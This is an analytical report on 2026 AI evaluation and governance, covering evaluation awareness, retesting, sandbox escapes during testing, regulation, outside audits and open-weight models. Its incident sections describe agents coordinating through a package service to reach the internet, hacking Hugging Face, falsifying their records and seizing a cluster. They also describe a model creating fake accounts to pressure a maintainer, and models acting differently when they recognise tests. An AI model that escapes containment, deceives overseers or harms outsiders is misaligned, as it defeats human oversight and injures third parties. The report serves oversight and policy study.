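*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i et al., 2026) measured how well 12 models could distinguish tests from real use. The benchmark contains 746 records of models at work, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real conversations and coding sessions. Each model read the records and answered up to five questions per record about whether it came from a test. The record's score was the share of "test" answers.

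They summarised the results with AUROC, the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen test a higher score than a randomly chosen real record, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect judge gets 1. The 12 models ranged from 0.76 to 0.89. Among the closed models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the newest from each company did best.

These figures show that models can recognise tests when asked, but not how often they consider the possibility unprompted. The measurement also has an elicitation problem, since questions that worked well for one model worked barely better than guessing for another. Li and colleagues chose questions separately for each model to reduce this problem. In a separate comparison of real coding sessions, they found that which model wrote a session explained about 11 percent of the variation in scores. Sessions written by Claude models generally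 looked more like real use, whichever model was judging.

Testers can also read a model's written reasoning for signs that it suspects a test. Li and colleagues cite an Anthropic system card in which the rate of such statements rose from 20 to 80 percent over the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5. They treat stated suspicion as a lower bound on actual suspicion, because a model may recognise a test without writing that down.

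*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes more recent figures, based on models' internal activity, from the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43 percent of the model's automated behavioural audits, the internal evidence connected recognition of a test to a specific choice the model made, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. cheema objects that the card does not show whether recognition made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. The criticism is fair, because without this information a reader can't tell whether to adjust the audit's results slightly or disregard them.

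One small experiment suggests that the effect can be large. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task that tempted them to cheat by taking a shortcut, then added one line saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring their behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's rate of cheating fell from 34 to 7 percent, while the earlier Fable 5.1's barely changed, from 57 to 53 percent. peralice called the work tentative, and had chosen the line because it seemed the most likely to have an effect. If the result holds more widely, tests would catch far less. Ten attempts would have a 98 percent chance of revealing a behaviour that occurs 34 percent of the time, but only about a 50 percent chance of revealing one that occurs 7 percent of the time.

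Most of this evidence concerns how models tend to behave rather than what they can do. A model that behaves well because it recognises a test may still show its full skill at hacking. But a model could also deliberately underperform on a capability test, which researchers have observed in experiments.

### Stronger elicitation and safety margins

An elicitation standard would set the minimum effort testers must make before reporting a negative result. Testers would disable safeguards, give the model good tools, make several attempts and report how performance changed with the token budget. If performance was still rising when the budget ran out, they would have to treat the score as a lower bound. Such a rule would have prevented the worst misreading of Booz Allen's first ranking. It can't account for a better harness written after the test, so testers would still be estimating a maximum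 they can't observe.

A safety margin allows for some of that uncertainty by requiring action before a model reaches the dangerous level. If a developer acts when a model's time horizon is 1/m of the dangerous one, and time horizons double every d months, the margin lasts

t = d × log₂(m) months.

In February 2026, AISI estimated that cyber time horizons were doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, a fourfold margin lasts about nine months. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 later exceeded the trend, so the margin may run out sooner, and a new harness could suddenly use up much of it.

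A wide margin can inconvenience legitimate users. When Anthropic released Fable 5.1, it chose a wider margin for cyberattacks and accepted that its filters would block some harmless requests. A developer under commercial pressure will want to narrow a margin that annoys customers. It is hard to decide how wide the margin should be when nobody knows how much ability the test missed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that companies' frameworks differed in the margins they left between test results and thresholds.

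### When to test again

A negative result should expire when the conditions it was obtained under change. A new version of the model, better tools, further training or a larger inference budget could each require a new test. The newer version of Mythos Preview is the clearest example, because a rule that required retesting only for new releases would not have covered it.

The cost of computation is a weak reason to test only once. The Decoder reports that, by AISI's figures, a 100-million-token run on a cyber range costs about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with the open-weight GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. At the median cost, 12 runs of GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy would cost about $2,000. The greater constraint is probably the specialists and time needed to design a new range that can still distinguish the best models.

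*The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) argues for continued testing after release because users, surroundings and methods of attack keep changing. It cites a security company's finding that attackers inserted malicious instructions into AI tools at more than 90 organisations in 2025. A test before release could not have recorded those attacks, and repeating the same test every month wouldn't find them either. Retesting keeps known measurements up to date, but testers have to learn about new dangers from other sources.

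### Evidence from inside the model

Researchers can check a model's activations, the numbers its network computes as it runs, for signs that it recognizes a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined six open-weight models with between 7 billion and 49 billion parameters. A simple classifier detected these signs in all six, with a best AUROC above 0.7 for each. In one family of models, the signs were already present after pre-training and grew stronger when developers fine-tuned the model on example answers. Developers are therefore unlikely to remove evaluation awareness just by changing the last stage of training.

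Researchers can also suppress the activity associated with recognising a test and run the test again. Li and colleagues cite several studies in which this changed how models behaved on safety tests. If a model cheats more when testers suppress this activity, its original good behaviour probably depended partly on recognising the test.

This is the most promising way to answer cheema's question about the size of the effect, but the tools are still crude. An AUROC of 0.7 means the classifier ranks a random pair wrongly about three times in ten. Suppressing one signal may also disturb other parts of the model, so a change in behaviour could have another cause. The method also requires access to the model's internals, which outside testers often lack. If behaviour doesn't change after suppression, that is weak evidence, as negative results usually are, because the researchers may have suppressed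 the wrong signal.

### Evidence from real use

Developers can make a test more realistic by building it from records of real use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) proposes running a new model on situations like those it will face, forecasting how often it will misbehave, and comparing the forecast with its behavior after release. This has a major advantage over an ordinary benchmark because developers can see when a forecast was wrong and improve the method.

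Agents are the hardest case because replaying their work faithfully may require testers to reconstruct the files, websites and databases the agents could change. Recorded conversations can also keep traces of the original model. When Li and colleagues replaced up to nine of the most recent messages with new ones, the original model's identity still affected whether the record looked like a test.

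Incidents give developers evidence that simulations cannot. In September 2026, Anthropic raised its assessment of catastrophic risk from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low" after disclosures about models' conduct during cybersecurity evaluations. In a resilient system, developers should revise their assessments this way, in response to what models actually do. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found too little incident reporting and monitoring to establish how well current safety practices reduce risk. *The Watchtower Imperative* cites a survey in which fewer than half of organisations actively monitored the AI systems they used, and only 9 percent of small firms did.

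A clean record is also weak evidence about rare events. If a developer monitors n independent uses and sees no serious incident, the true rate could be as high as about 3/n, at 95 percent confidence. Ten million uses without a serious incident are therefore compatible with a rate of 300 per billion. This calculation assumes that the developer would have recognised every serious incident among the monitored uses.

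## Danger before release and outside checks on developers

Many rules about AI assume that a model becomes dangerous when its developer releases it. If so, a capability evaluation only has to finish before release. The assumption makes sense for misuse by outsiders, who can't ask a model for help with a pathogen while the model exists only on the developer's computers. It makes less sense for theft, because a thief can copy a model's parameters as soon as they exist. It fails for a model that does harm by its own actions, because such a model needs only tools and network access.

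Models now get tools long before release. In reinforcement learning, a model often practises tasks by running programs on real computers, and many capability evaluations work the same way. Developers try to contain the model in a sandbox, a virtual computer that limits what it can run and reach. They may also deploy a model internally, meaning that staff use it in their own work, before releasing it or without ever releasing it. OpenAI paused the internal deployment of one model after several incidents, including one in which the model tried to get round a security scanner through a series of steps that could each look acceptable on their own.

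### What the rules cover

The main duties in the EU's AI Act fall on companies that place a model on the European market, and Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before that point. California's SB 53 goes further by requiring large developers to explain how they manage catastrophic risks from internal use and to send summaries of their assessments to the state. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written with both laws in mind, covers models the company has deployed externally, but it covers internal deployment only "in some cases", where the risk is that a model gets around oversight. A model still in training or testing does not clearly fall into either category.

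Company policies make a similar distinction. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model that reaches the "High" level of a dangerous capability needs adequate safeguards before the company deploys it. The framework requires safeguards during development only at the next level, "Critical". This leaves a gap for undeployed models that can do damage but fall short of Critical. In July 2026 a model of this kind took part in breaking into another company.

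### The attack on Hugging Face

In May and June 2026, OpenAI trained several research models that it did not intend to release. The models ran as agents in separate sandboxes with no direct internet access, but they could install software through OpenAI's internal package service. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the agents turned this service into a message board and then into a route to the internet. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that staff saw an alert in June.

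| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI's staff did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Left each other messages and reached the internet | One team noticed, but the people who led the July response didn't know about the message board |
| 27 June | Used the message board to move through the network | On-call staff received an alert and decided that the evaluation could continue |
| 4–5 July | Overloaded the package service until it failed | Security staff opened an incident, later rebuilt the service, and evaluations resumed |
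| 8 July | Set up a new message board and got back onto the internet | Nothing |
| 11–12 July | Broke into Hugging Face's servers | Nothing |
| 19 July | Took control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters | A new alert led staff to begin stopping the evaluation |

OpenAI did not know its agents were attacking Hugging Face, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, four days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own evaluation.

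The evaluation was ExploitGym, a set of 898 capture-the-flag tasks. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of them, some of which were impossible by mistake. Of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, 93 percent were among those 198. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), carried out with the safety group Redwood Research, found that about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce any flag without solving the task. But they believed the automatic scorer would also check how they had obtained the flag, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version made no such check, so the attack could not have raised their scores.

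Some agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and joined anyway. Others refused, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data. METR's researchers had too many long transcripts to read themselves, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they described as often unreliable. Their totals are therefore approximate. The sequence of events is better established because the two reports describe it in largely the same way.

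The model that did most of this was for internal use only. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Greenblatt (2026) attributed roughly 5 percent of the activity to GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's flagship at the time. A rule that applied only to released models would therefore have missed nearly all of it.

OpenAI also had safeguards that it did not use while deliberately testing models' ability to attack, because it had built them for customers. In a later test, models were over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure when they ran with the instructions and supporting software of the public ChatGPT. The company's monitors, which read a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct, were not running on this evaluation either. OpenAI calculated that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents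 breached Hugging Face. That result somewhat overstates the monitors' effectiveness, because OpenAI had used the incident to improve them.

It is doubtful whether SB 53 required OpenAI to report the attack. The damage was far below the law's threshold for a catastrophe, and loss of control counts as a reportable incident only if it kills or injures someone. A model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring can also count, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The agents experimented with falsifying their own records, and METR found successful examples in about 7 percent of the transcripts it evaluated. But these were small trials, and it is debatable whether they met the standard.

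### A test that reached real people

The second case happened during one of AISI's own cyber evaluations. On 28 July, the institute noticed unusual data leaving its systems. Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* reports that in 10 of 122 runs, an agent had acted against real people or organisations without permission. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol.

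Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) gives the figure for its own model as 9 of 43 runs, or 21 percent. That leaves one run among the other 79. The task was to retrieve a flag from a simulated network. In the worst run, according to AISI (2026), Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. AISI found that no real-world harm resulted.

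AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off some of their safeguards. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, notes that nobody had explicitly told the agents what not to do online. This makes the case a little less alarming as evidence about the model, but most people would know that they shouldn't invent false identities to deceive a stranger, even if nobody had told them so.

The model often reasoned that its targets were part of the simulation. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested that explanation by recreating the situation in simulations. Mythos 5 again gave invalid reasons for concluding that its targets weren't real. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly, but to a lesser degree. These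 results weaken a common excuse for bad behaviour in tests, that the model knew nothing was at stake. A model's stated belief that it is in a simulation may be a rationalisation, and Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour in tests as important evidence even when the model's reasoning includes that belief.

No rule about releasing models could have prevented this incident, because the testing itself created the danger. The conditions that help testers elicit a model's capabilities also make an escape more harmful, so testers need better containment than ordinary users do. AISI has since strengthened its sandboxes and monitoring, and it no longer enables internet access by default.

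Other developers had similar problems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during evaluations that one outside partner had built. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them. Meta disclosed that a model in development had hacked a third party after a testing company made a similar mistake, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026).

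### Pauses and a faster off switch

OpenAI paused some of its training twice. The first pause, in August, lasted two weeks and was the first time the company had halted any AI development over safety, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). The immediate reason was that a different model, Astra, had been rated Critical, which required a pause under the company's policy. OpenAI also tightened its research rules, which now require monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in training or evaluation. After a severe alert, staff are supposed to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

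On 20 September another internal research model found a gap in the network filtering and got out of a restricted training environment. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the control meant to halt it failed. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October. During the pause it also delayed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. That model had become more persistent at completing tasks but "didn't quite meet the bar", the company's head of safety systems told Beaumont (*OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, 2026).

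In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out new arrangements that begin during research rather than at release. Frontier training takes place without live internet access. A model needs one review before it moves from research to staff use and another before public release. A central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* goes further, arguing that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The company says it is still working towards full safety cases, the evidence-based arguments used in aviation and nuclear power.

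The reviews probably matter more than the 35 seconds. In the Hugging Face case, almost eight weeks passed between when a team first noticed the agents on the internet and the order to stop. A faster switch would have saved only minutes. The 30-minute rule addresses the longer delay, since staff who were unsure on 27 June would have had to pause the evaluation instead of letting it run. However, OpenAI made the rule itself and can change it.

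### A lawsuit and a disputed exemption

California sued OpenAI on 16 November, the Los Angeles Times reported, alleging that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. Unlike a release rule, a lawsuit like this lets a court ask whether a company was careless without first deciding whether it had deployed anything. But the lawsuit comes after the damage, and a court may take years to decide it.

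European officials have more direct powers. The EU's AI Office can now demand documents, conduct evaluations and request access to advanced models (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The Commission can fine a company up to 3 percent of its global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and restrict a model's access to the market. Refusing a request for information is itself punishable (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models*). Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as that month.

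An investigation would have to deal with the research exemption. The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers argue it puts this kind of testing outside the Act. The wording of Article 2(8) supports them, since OpenAI was testing a model that it never meant to sell. But Article 55 requires providers of the most capable models to assess and reduce risks that may stem from their "development" as well as from their sale or use. Including that word would have very little effect if everything before release were exempt.

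The Commission's case looks stronger for GPT-5.6 Sol if that model was already on the European market, because tests of it would then be hard to describe as research before release. The case looks weaker for the internal model, although that model did most of the damage. A company could exploit this difference by keeping its most capable model private and using it to do research or improve the models it sells. Lawmakers could remove most of the uncertainty by limiting the exemption to models that can't act outside a sandbox, or to those much less capable than anything on the market.

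### Promises that companies can rewrite

Until such rules exist, a developer's treatment of unreleased models depends mostly on its own policy. OpenAI (2025) described the safety commitments it had made at international summits as voluntary, and its first framework dates from December 2023. Under the 2025 version, a group of senior staff recommends safeguards, the company's leaders can reject the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the leaders' decisions, so everyone in the process works for the company or sits on its board.

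The 2025 framework also lets OpenAI relax its requirements if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability but without comparable safeguards. OpenAI reasons that such a release would raise the risk for everyone and limit how much its own safeguards could achieve. The company would first have to confirm that this had happened, announce the change, judge that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and keep its safeguards stricter than the competitor's.

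Anthropic made a related change in February 2026 with version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy had committed the company to stop training more capable models if its safeguards were not ready. Version 3 dropped the commitment to do so regardless of what other developers did. Anthropic argued that if careful developers paused alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace.

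These arguments have some force for misuse, because a company that refuses to help with a cyberattack prevents much less harm if anyone can already get that help from a careless competitor's model. The arguments are much weaker for accidents inside a laboratory. A competitor's recklessness does not make OpenAI's own agents safer to run unmonitored, and two poorly contained models are more dangerous than one. A clause of this kind should therefore not apply to containment or monitoring. OpenAI's two pauses also suggest that a leading developer can stop alone for a week or two and recover, though they provide little evidence about whether it could stop for a year.

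OpenAI's August pause is the best evidence that a voluntary policy can bind a company. OpenAI had written down what it would do at the Critical level, and it then did so at some sacrifice. But the policy was out of date by then. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that the company was rewriting the whole framework. Outsiders can't easily tell whether new evidence or commercial pressure prompted a particular change.

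### Who gets to look

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose that independent experts verify developers' safety claims using secure access to non-public information. The auditors would examine the whole company, including its internal deployment, security and decision-making, because a model can do harm without reaching a customer. The paper defines four levels of assurance. At the first, which the paper calls the peak of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. The second requires more access and less trust, and is the paper's near-term goal for the leading developers. At the fourth, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company. Nobody yet knows how to audit at either of the top two levels.

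METR's work on the Hugging Face attack shows both how useful and how limited outside access can be. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI over several visits and received about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' raw reasoning. They established what the agents were trying to do, which the public would otherwise have had to take OpenAI's word for. But OpenAI set the dates they could examine. The inquiry did not cover the earlier incidents in training, the later takeover of OpenAI's own systems, the quality of the company's safeguards or its plans for repair, so the researchers could not judge the company's conduct.

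OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report. METR said that, except where noted, the company had redacted nothing important to METR's conclusions. METR took no payment, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. It also admitted that it had worried about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this affected some of its decisions about drafting and redaction, though it stood by its conclusions. Any investigator that needs an invitation will face this pressure, however honest its staff are.

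In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both moved to longer arrangements. Anthropic announced in October that six METR staff would have access similar to an employee's, and compared them to the examiners that regulators station inside banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each within an agreed scope. The four organizations can publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. METR had also reported in October that there were gaps in the system OpenAI used to monitor its AI agents internally.

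These evaluators have less power than bank examiners, whom banks can't turn away, because they work under agreements with the developers they examine. Developers can decline, and according to *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026), Anthropic did so in September when it released Claude Mythos 5.1 without submitting it to AISI, the first time it had bypassed the institute. The US federal review is also voluntary, and Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported in August that the government had not published its details.

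### Making outside checks dependable

Evaluators need access well before release. If they first see a model in the week before launch, they have missed the training and testing, which is when the Hugging Face attack took place. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* asks governments to strengthen public bodies that evaluate models before deployment. This would help with misuse but may come too late for this kind of accident. A better trigger for outside evaluation would be the first time a developer gives tools to act to a model above some level of capability. OpenAI's new monitoring rule already works roughly this way, so the idea is at least workable.

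Giving outsiders access can also improve a company's own search. Anthropic first looked for incidents in about 141,000 transcripts and found three. It discovered a fourth, from January, that the first search had missed while it was assembling transcripts to share with METR, which had not yet examined anything. Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts, of which a first scan flagged 9.2 million for closer review, and found nothing else as serious.

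An auditor's independence depends largely on who chooses the questions. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial ties, work under standard terms so that companies can't shop for a lenient auditor, and wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. Those rules would help, but METR took no money from OpenAI and still could not look outside the agreed dates. A commenter on the LessWrong version of METR's report called for a law that would give investigators the kind of access the US National Transportation Safety Board has after a plane crash, once an incident passes a set level of severity. That seems right for serious incidents, but for routine checks, an invited evaluator with broad access may well learn more than an official whom the company's lawyers treat as an opponent.

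A duty to report should apply before anyone dies or damage reaches a billion dollars. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes a proposal that companies log all such incidents and let independent researchers investigate the worst, or at least review the company's own investigation. If the law required a report whenever a model reached a system outside its test, OpenAI would have had to file one in late May, more than six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. Regulators would receive many trivial reports under such a rule and would need staff to read them.

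Those people are scarce. The EU's enforcement unit had 36 staff in July 2026, which would be about one person for every two models above the Act's compute threshold at the end of the year if Kumar and Manning's median forecast is right. METR used three researchers and extensive AI assistance to study a single week of a single incident, with the company's cooperation. The unit could manage a few investigations like that at once, but it could not monitor every major developer from inside, so it will depend on embedded evaluators and whistleblowers to tell it where to look.

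Authority to stop work is the weakest part of the current system. An embedded evaluator can publish a warning, but it may take weeks and be redacted first. The EU can restrict a model's access to the market, but this does not directly affect a developer that never planned to sell the model. Members of Congress were working on an "AI Kill Switch" bill in August. A power to stop any training run at will would be easy to abuse, and false alarms would be expensive, because a halted run can leave thousands of chips idle. A narrower power would let a regulator order a halt of a few days when a model has left its sandbox, but require evidence that a court could review for a longer one. On 27 June, the decision whether to stop belonged to on-call staff at the company running the evaluation, and nobody outside the company knew they faced it.

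## Open-weight models and how much time a control buys

Outside checks on a leading developer can stop people from misusing its model only while nobody else offers an equally capable one. Once another developer publishes the weights of such a model, anyone the first company would have refused can download it. Controls on the leading developers therefore buy time against misuse, and how much depends on how far open-weight models trail closed ones. (Containing a developer's own agents is just as useful after an open model has caught up.)

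### Why nobody can undo a release

A developer that runs a model on its own computers can monitor users, filter dangerous answers, ban customers and withdraw the model. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* points out that a developer permanently loses these options when it publishes the weights, because people can copy the model and run it on computers the developer doesn't control. Before release, the developer can still train the model to refuse dangerous requests, but users can often reverse that training.

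Even the safeguards that remain have been weak in some leading open models. Refusals hardly slowed AISI's tests of two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, found that GLM-5.2 would help develop cyberattacks and blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than the American models CAISI compared it with.

### Measuring the gap

Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. Its average for January 2023 to October 2025 was three months. Epoch compares models using its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into one number. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, Epoch took the highest-scoring open model then available and found the latest date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. The gap for each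 day was the time between these two dates.

"Not significantly better" is a generous standard. Epoch recalculated the index many times from random samples of the benchmark results, and counted an open model as having caught up if it scored higher than the closed model in at least 5 percent of the recalculations. If an open model had to have the higher score on the index itself, the average gap would be six months. For example, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, scored 151.6, above GPT-5 (150.0, August 2025) but below Gemini 3 Pro (153.5, November 2025), so by the stricter rule it was at least five months behind. The four-month figure is still the better one for deciding when defences must be ready, because it marks when an open model might have caught up.

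Epoch gives two reasons why the true gap may be larger. Open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers tune them more aggressively to public ones. Closed developers also don't always release their best models, so the real frontier may be ahead of the measured one. Mantell and Stewart (2026) also report in *The Epoch Brief* that when Epoch gave six models 11 tasks like those its staff do, the open models struggled even with the well-defined ones.

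These two biases affect defenders differently. A model that developers have tuned to the benchmarks is less dangerous than its score suggests. An unreleased model gives defenders extra warning only if its developer tells them what it can do.

Later measurements are roughly consistent with Epoch's. On AISI's 70 short cyber tasks, GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier. On a simulated company network, it matched only a model released almost seven months earlier, though AISI considers this weaker evidence because it has few such networks. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, from October, used a cybersecurity version of Epoch's index. The best open model, GLM-5.3, scored 160, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162).

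*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), the most recent measurement, takes each open model's score on a general index and looks for the first day a publicly available closed model reached it.

| Date in 2026 | Ability | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| May (Epoch AI) | General | 4 months, or 6 by the stricter rule |
| July (AISI) | Cyberattacks | 4 to 7 months |
| September (Epoch AI) | Reasoning about photos of furniture assembly | About 7 months |
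| October (Barry) | Cyberattacks | 6 to 7 months |
| December (Raschka) | General, best open model | 93 days |
| December (Raschka) | General, best American open model | 177 days |

It is hard to tell whether the gap is closing. AISI had measured a cyber gap of 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025, so its July result looked like a sign that open models were catching up quickly. Barry's later figure is close to the earlier range, but it comes from different tests, and some of the scores are based on only a few tests.

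Individual waits can also be much shorter than the average. Raschka's leading open model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, which matched Claude Fable 5.1. The gap was 93 days on 3 December, but Moonshot had published the weights on 4 November, 64 days after Fable 5.1's release. Anyone preparing for downloadable models as capable as Fable 5.1 therefore had about two months. None of the measurements in the table covers biology.

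### What a gaming card can run

The largest open models are too big for a home computer. Amazon Ergo, the American model in the table, has about 1.1 trillion parameters. Compressed to roughly half a byte each, they would fill the memory of 19 high-end gaming cards. It is easier to rent a server with eight B300 chips, which has more than enough memory and would cost about $58 an hour at November's price of $7.19 per chip.

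Smaller models take longer to catch up but are even harder to control. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that a single gaming card costing under $2,500 could run models that matched the frontier of 6 to 12 months earlier. Epoch first calculated how large a model the card could hold:

memory = parameters + stored text + overhead

A 40-billion-parameter model at 0.54 bytes per parameter needs about 20.1 gibibytes (GiB) of memory. Epoch added 6.6 GiB for the text the model is working on and 2 GiB for overhead, which brought the total to 28.7 of the card's 29.8 GiB. It then fitted one trend line to the best models below this size and another to the frontier, and measured the average time between the two lines.

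The lag was between 6.3 and 7.4 months on three benchmark measures, but 12.4 months on LM Arena, where people vote for the answers they prefer. That difference fits Epoch's warning that developers are more likely to tune small models to specific benchmarks. The memory calculation also assumes about 8,000 tokens of text. A reasoning model that writes 20,000 tokens needs about 15 GiB to store them, which leaves room for only about 25 billion parameters. The lag is therefore probably longer for work that needs a lot of reasoning, including complex cyberattacks.

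Even so, a year is short compared with the time it takes to pass and enforce a law. One gaming card is also far below the 16-chip limit in MIRI's draft treaty.

### The falling cost of running a model

Cost determines how many people can use a capability and how often they can try. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. The paper tracks the cheapest way to reach fixed scores on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3-mini could score 75 percent on a test of PhD-level science for about $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna could do it for $0.0004 a question.

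At this rate, a task that costs $100 today would cost 10 cents after

t = log(100 / 0.10) / log(13) ≈ 2.7 years.

The 13-fold figure measures the cost of running models, not training them, so a regulator can't use it to predict when a dangerous model will fall below a training-compute threshold.

Roodman and Bye also found that the decline slows over time. The cost of a newly achieved score falls at a rate of 75-fold a year at first, but at 4.7-fold a year two years later. If the rate slows smoothly between those points, the $100 task still takes about 2.7 years to reach 10 cents, but it reaches $1 after 1.4 years instead of 1.8. More of the drop therefore comes early, when defenders have had the least time to prepare.

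*The Price of Progress* (2025) found that prices fall more slowly, by 5-fold to 10-fold a year, which would lengthen the 2.7 years to between 3 and 4.3. A reader of Roodman and Bye's essay objected that AI companies sell at a loss with investors' money. Someone who runs a downloaded model on rented chips wouldn't get that subsidy from the model's developer, so list prices may exaggerate how quickly private misuse gets cheaper.

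### Safeguards meant to survive modification

If users can undo a model's refusals, developers might instead try to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance*. They removed text related to biological threats from the training data, then trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. To imitate a determined user, they fine-tuned the models on as many as 300 million tokens of the kind of text they had removed.

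The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of this training, more than ten times as many as the best earlier methods did. Safeguards added after pre-training had usually failed within a few dozen steps. The researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities in the filtered models.

This is a large improvement, but a serious adversary could do much more fine-tuning than the test did. By the 6ND formula, the fine-tuning took about 1.2 × 10^19 FLOP, which one H100 running at 40 percent of top speed could do in about nine hours. Suitable text and the expertise to choose it are probably harder to obtain than the computing power. The models could also still use dangerous information when someone supplied it in the prompt or through a search tool, because filtering removes knowledge but not the ability to reason about it.

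Filtering training data probably works better against biological misuse than against hacking. A developer can remove specialised texts about pathogens and still have a useful general model, but much of what a model needs for cyberattacks is ordinary programming knowledge. Filtering also protects the public only if every comparable open model is filtered, since a malicious user will choose one that isn't.

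Claims that a safeguard is durable need careful testing. In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi and colleagues (2024) re-examined two earlier defences and found that small changes in the fine-tuning could defeat them. A better approach is to test the most dangerous version of a model that the testers can make. Before releasing its gpt-oss models in August 2025, OpenAI trained the larger one to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*). That version still did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below its "High" level of danger. A test like this can justify a release, but later techniques may get more capability out of the same weights, which the developer can't withdraw after release.

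### Using the delay

Toner, a researcher at Georgetown's CSET and former OpenAI board member, argues in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025) that governments should plan for dangerous capabilities to spread. As costs fall, keeping a capability from most people requires increasingly intrusive control over computing. Toner calls the period between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability an adaptation buffer, and would use it to make society harder to harm.

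Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had set out what this might involve in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*. They define adaptation as reducing the harm expected from a capability that has already spread to a given extent, and sort the measures by where they interrupt the harm. Applied to the two threats here, their scheme might look like this:

| Aim | Cyberattack | Engineered pathogen |
|---|---|---|
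| Avoid the harmful use | Prosecute criminal groups | Screen orders for synthetic DNA |
| Defend against it | Repair software flaws quickly | Detect outbreaks early and filter indoor air |
| Remedy the damage | Restore systems from backups | Develop vaccines and treatments |

A buffer is useful only if it lasts longer than the defence takes to build. A simple estimate of the time available is

time to prepare = early access + gap at release − time lost before anyone acts.

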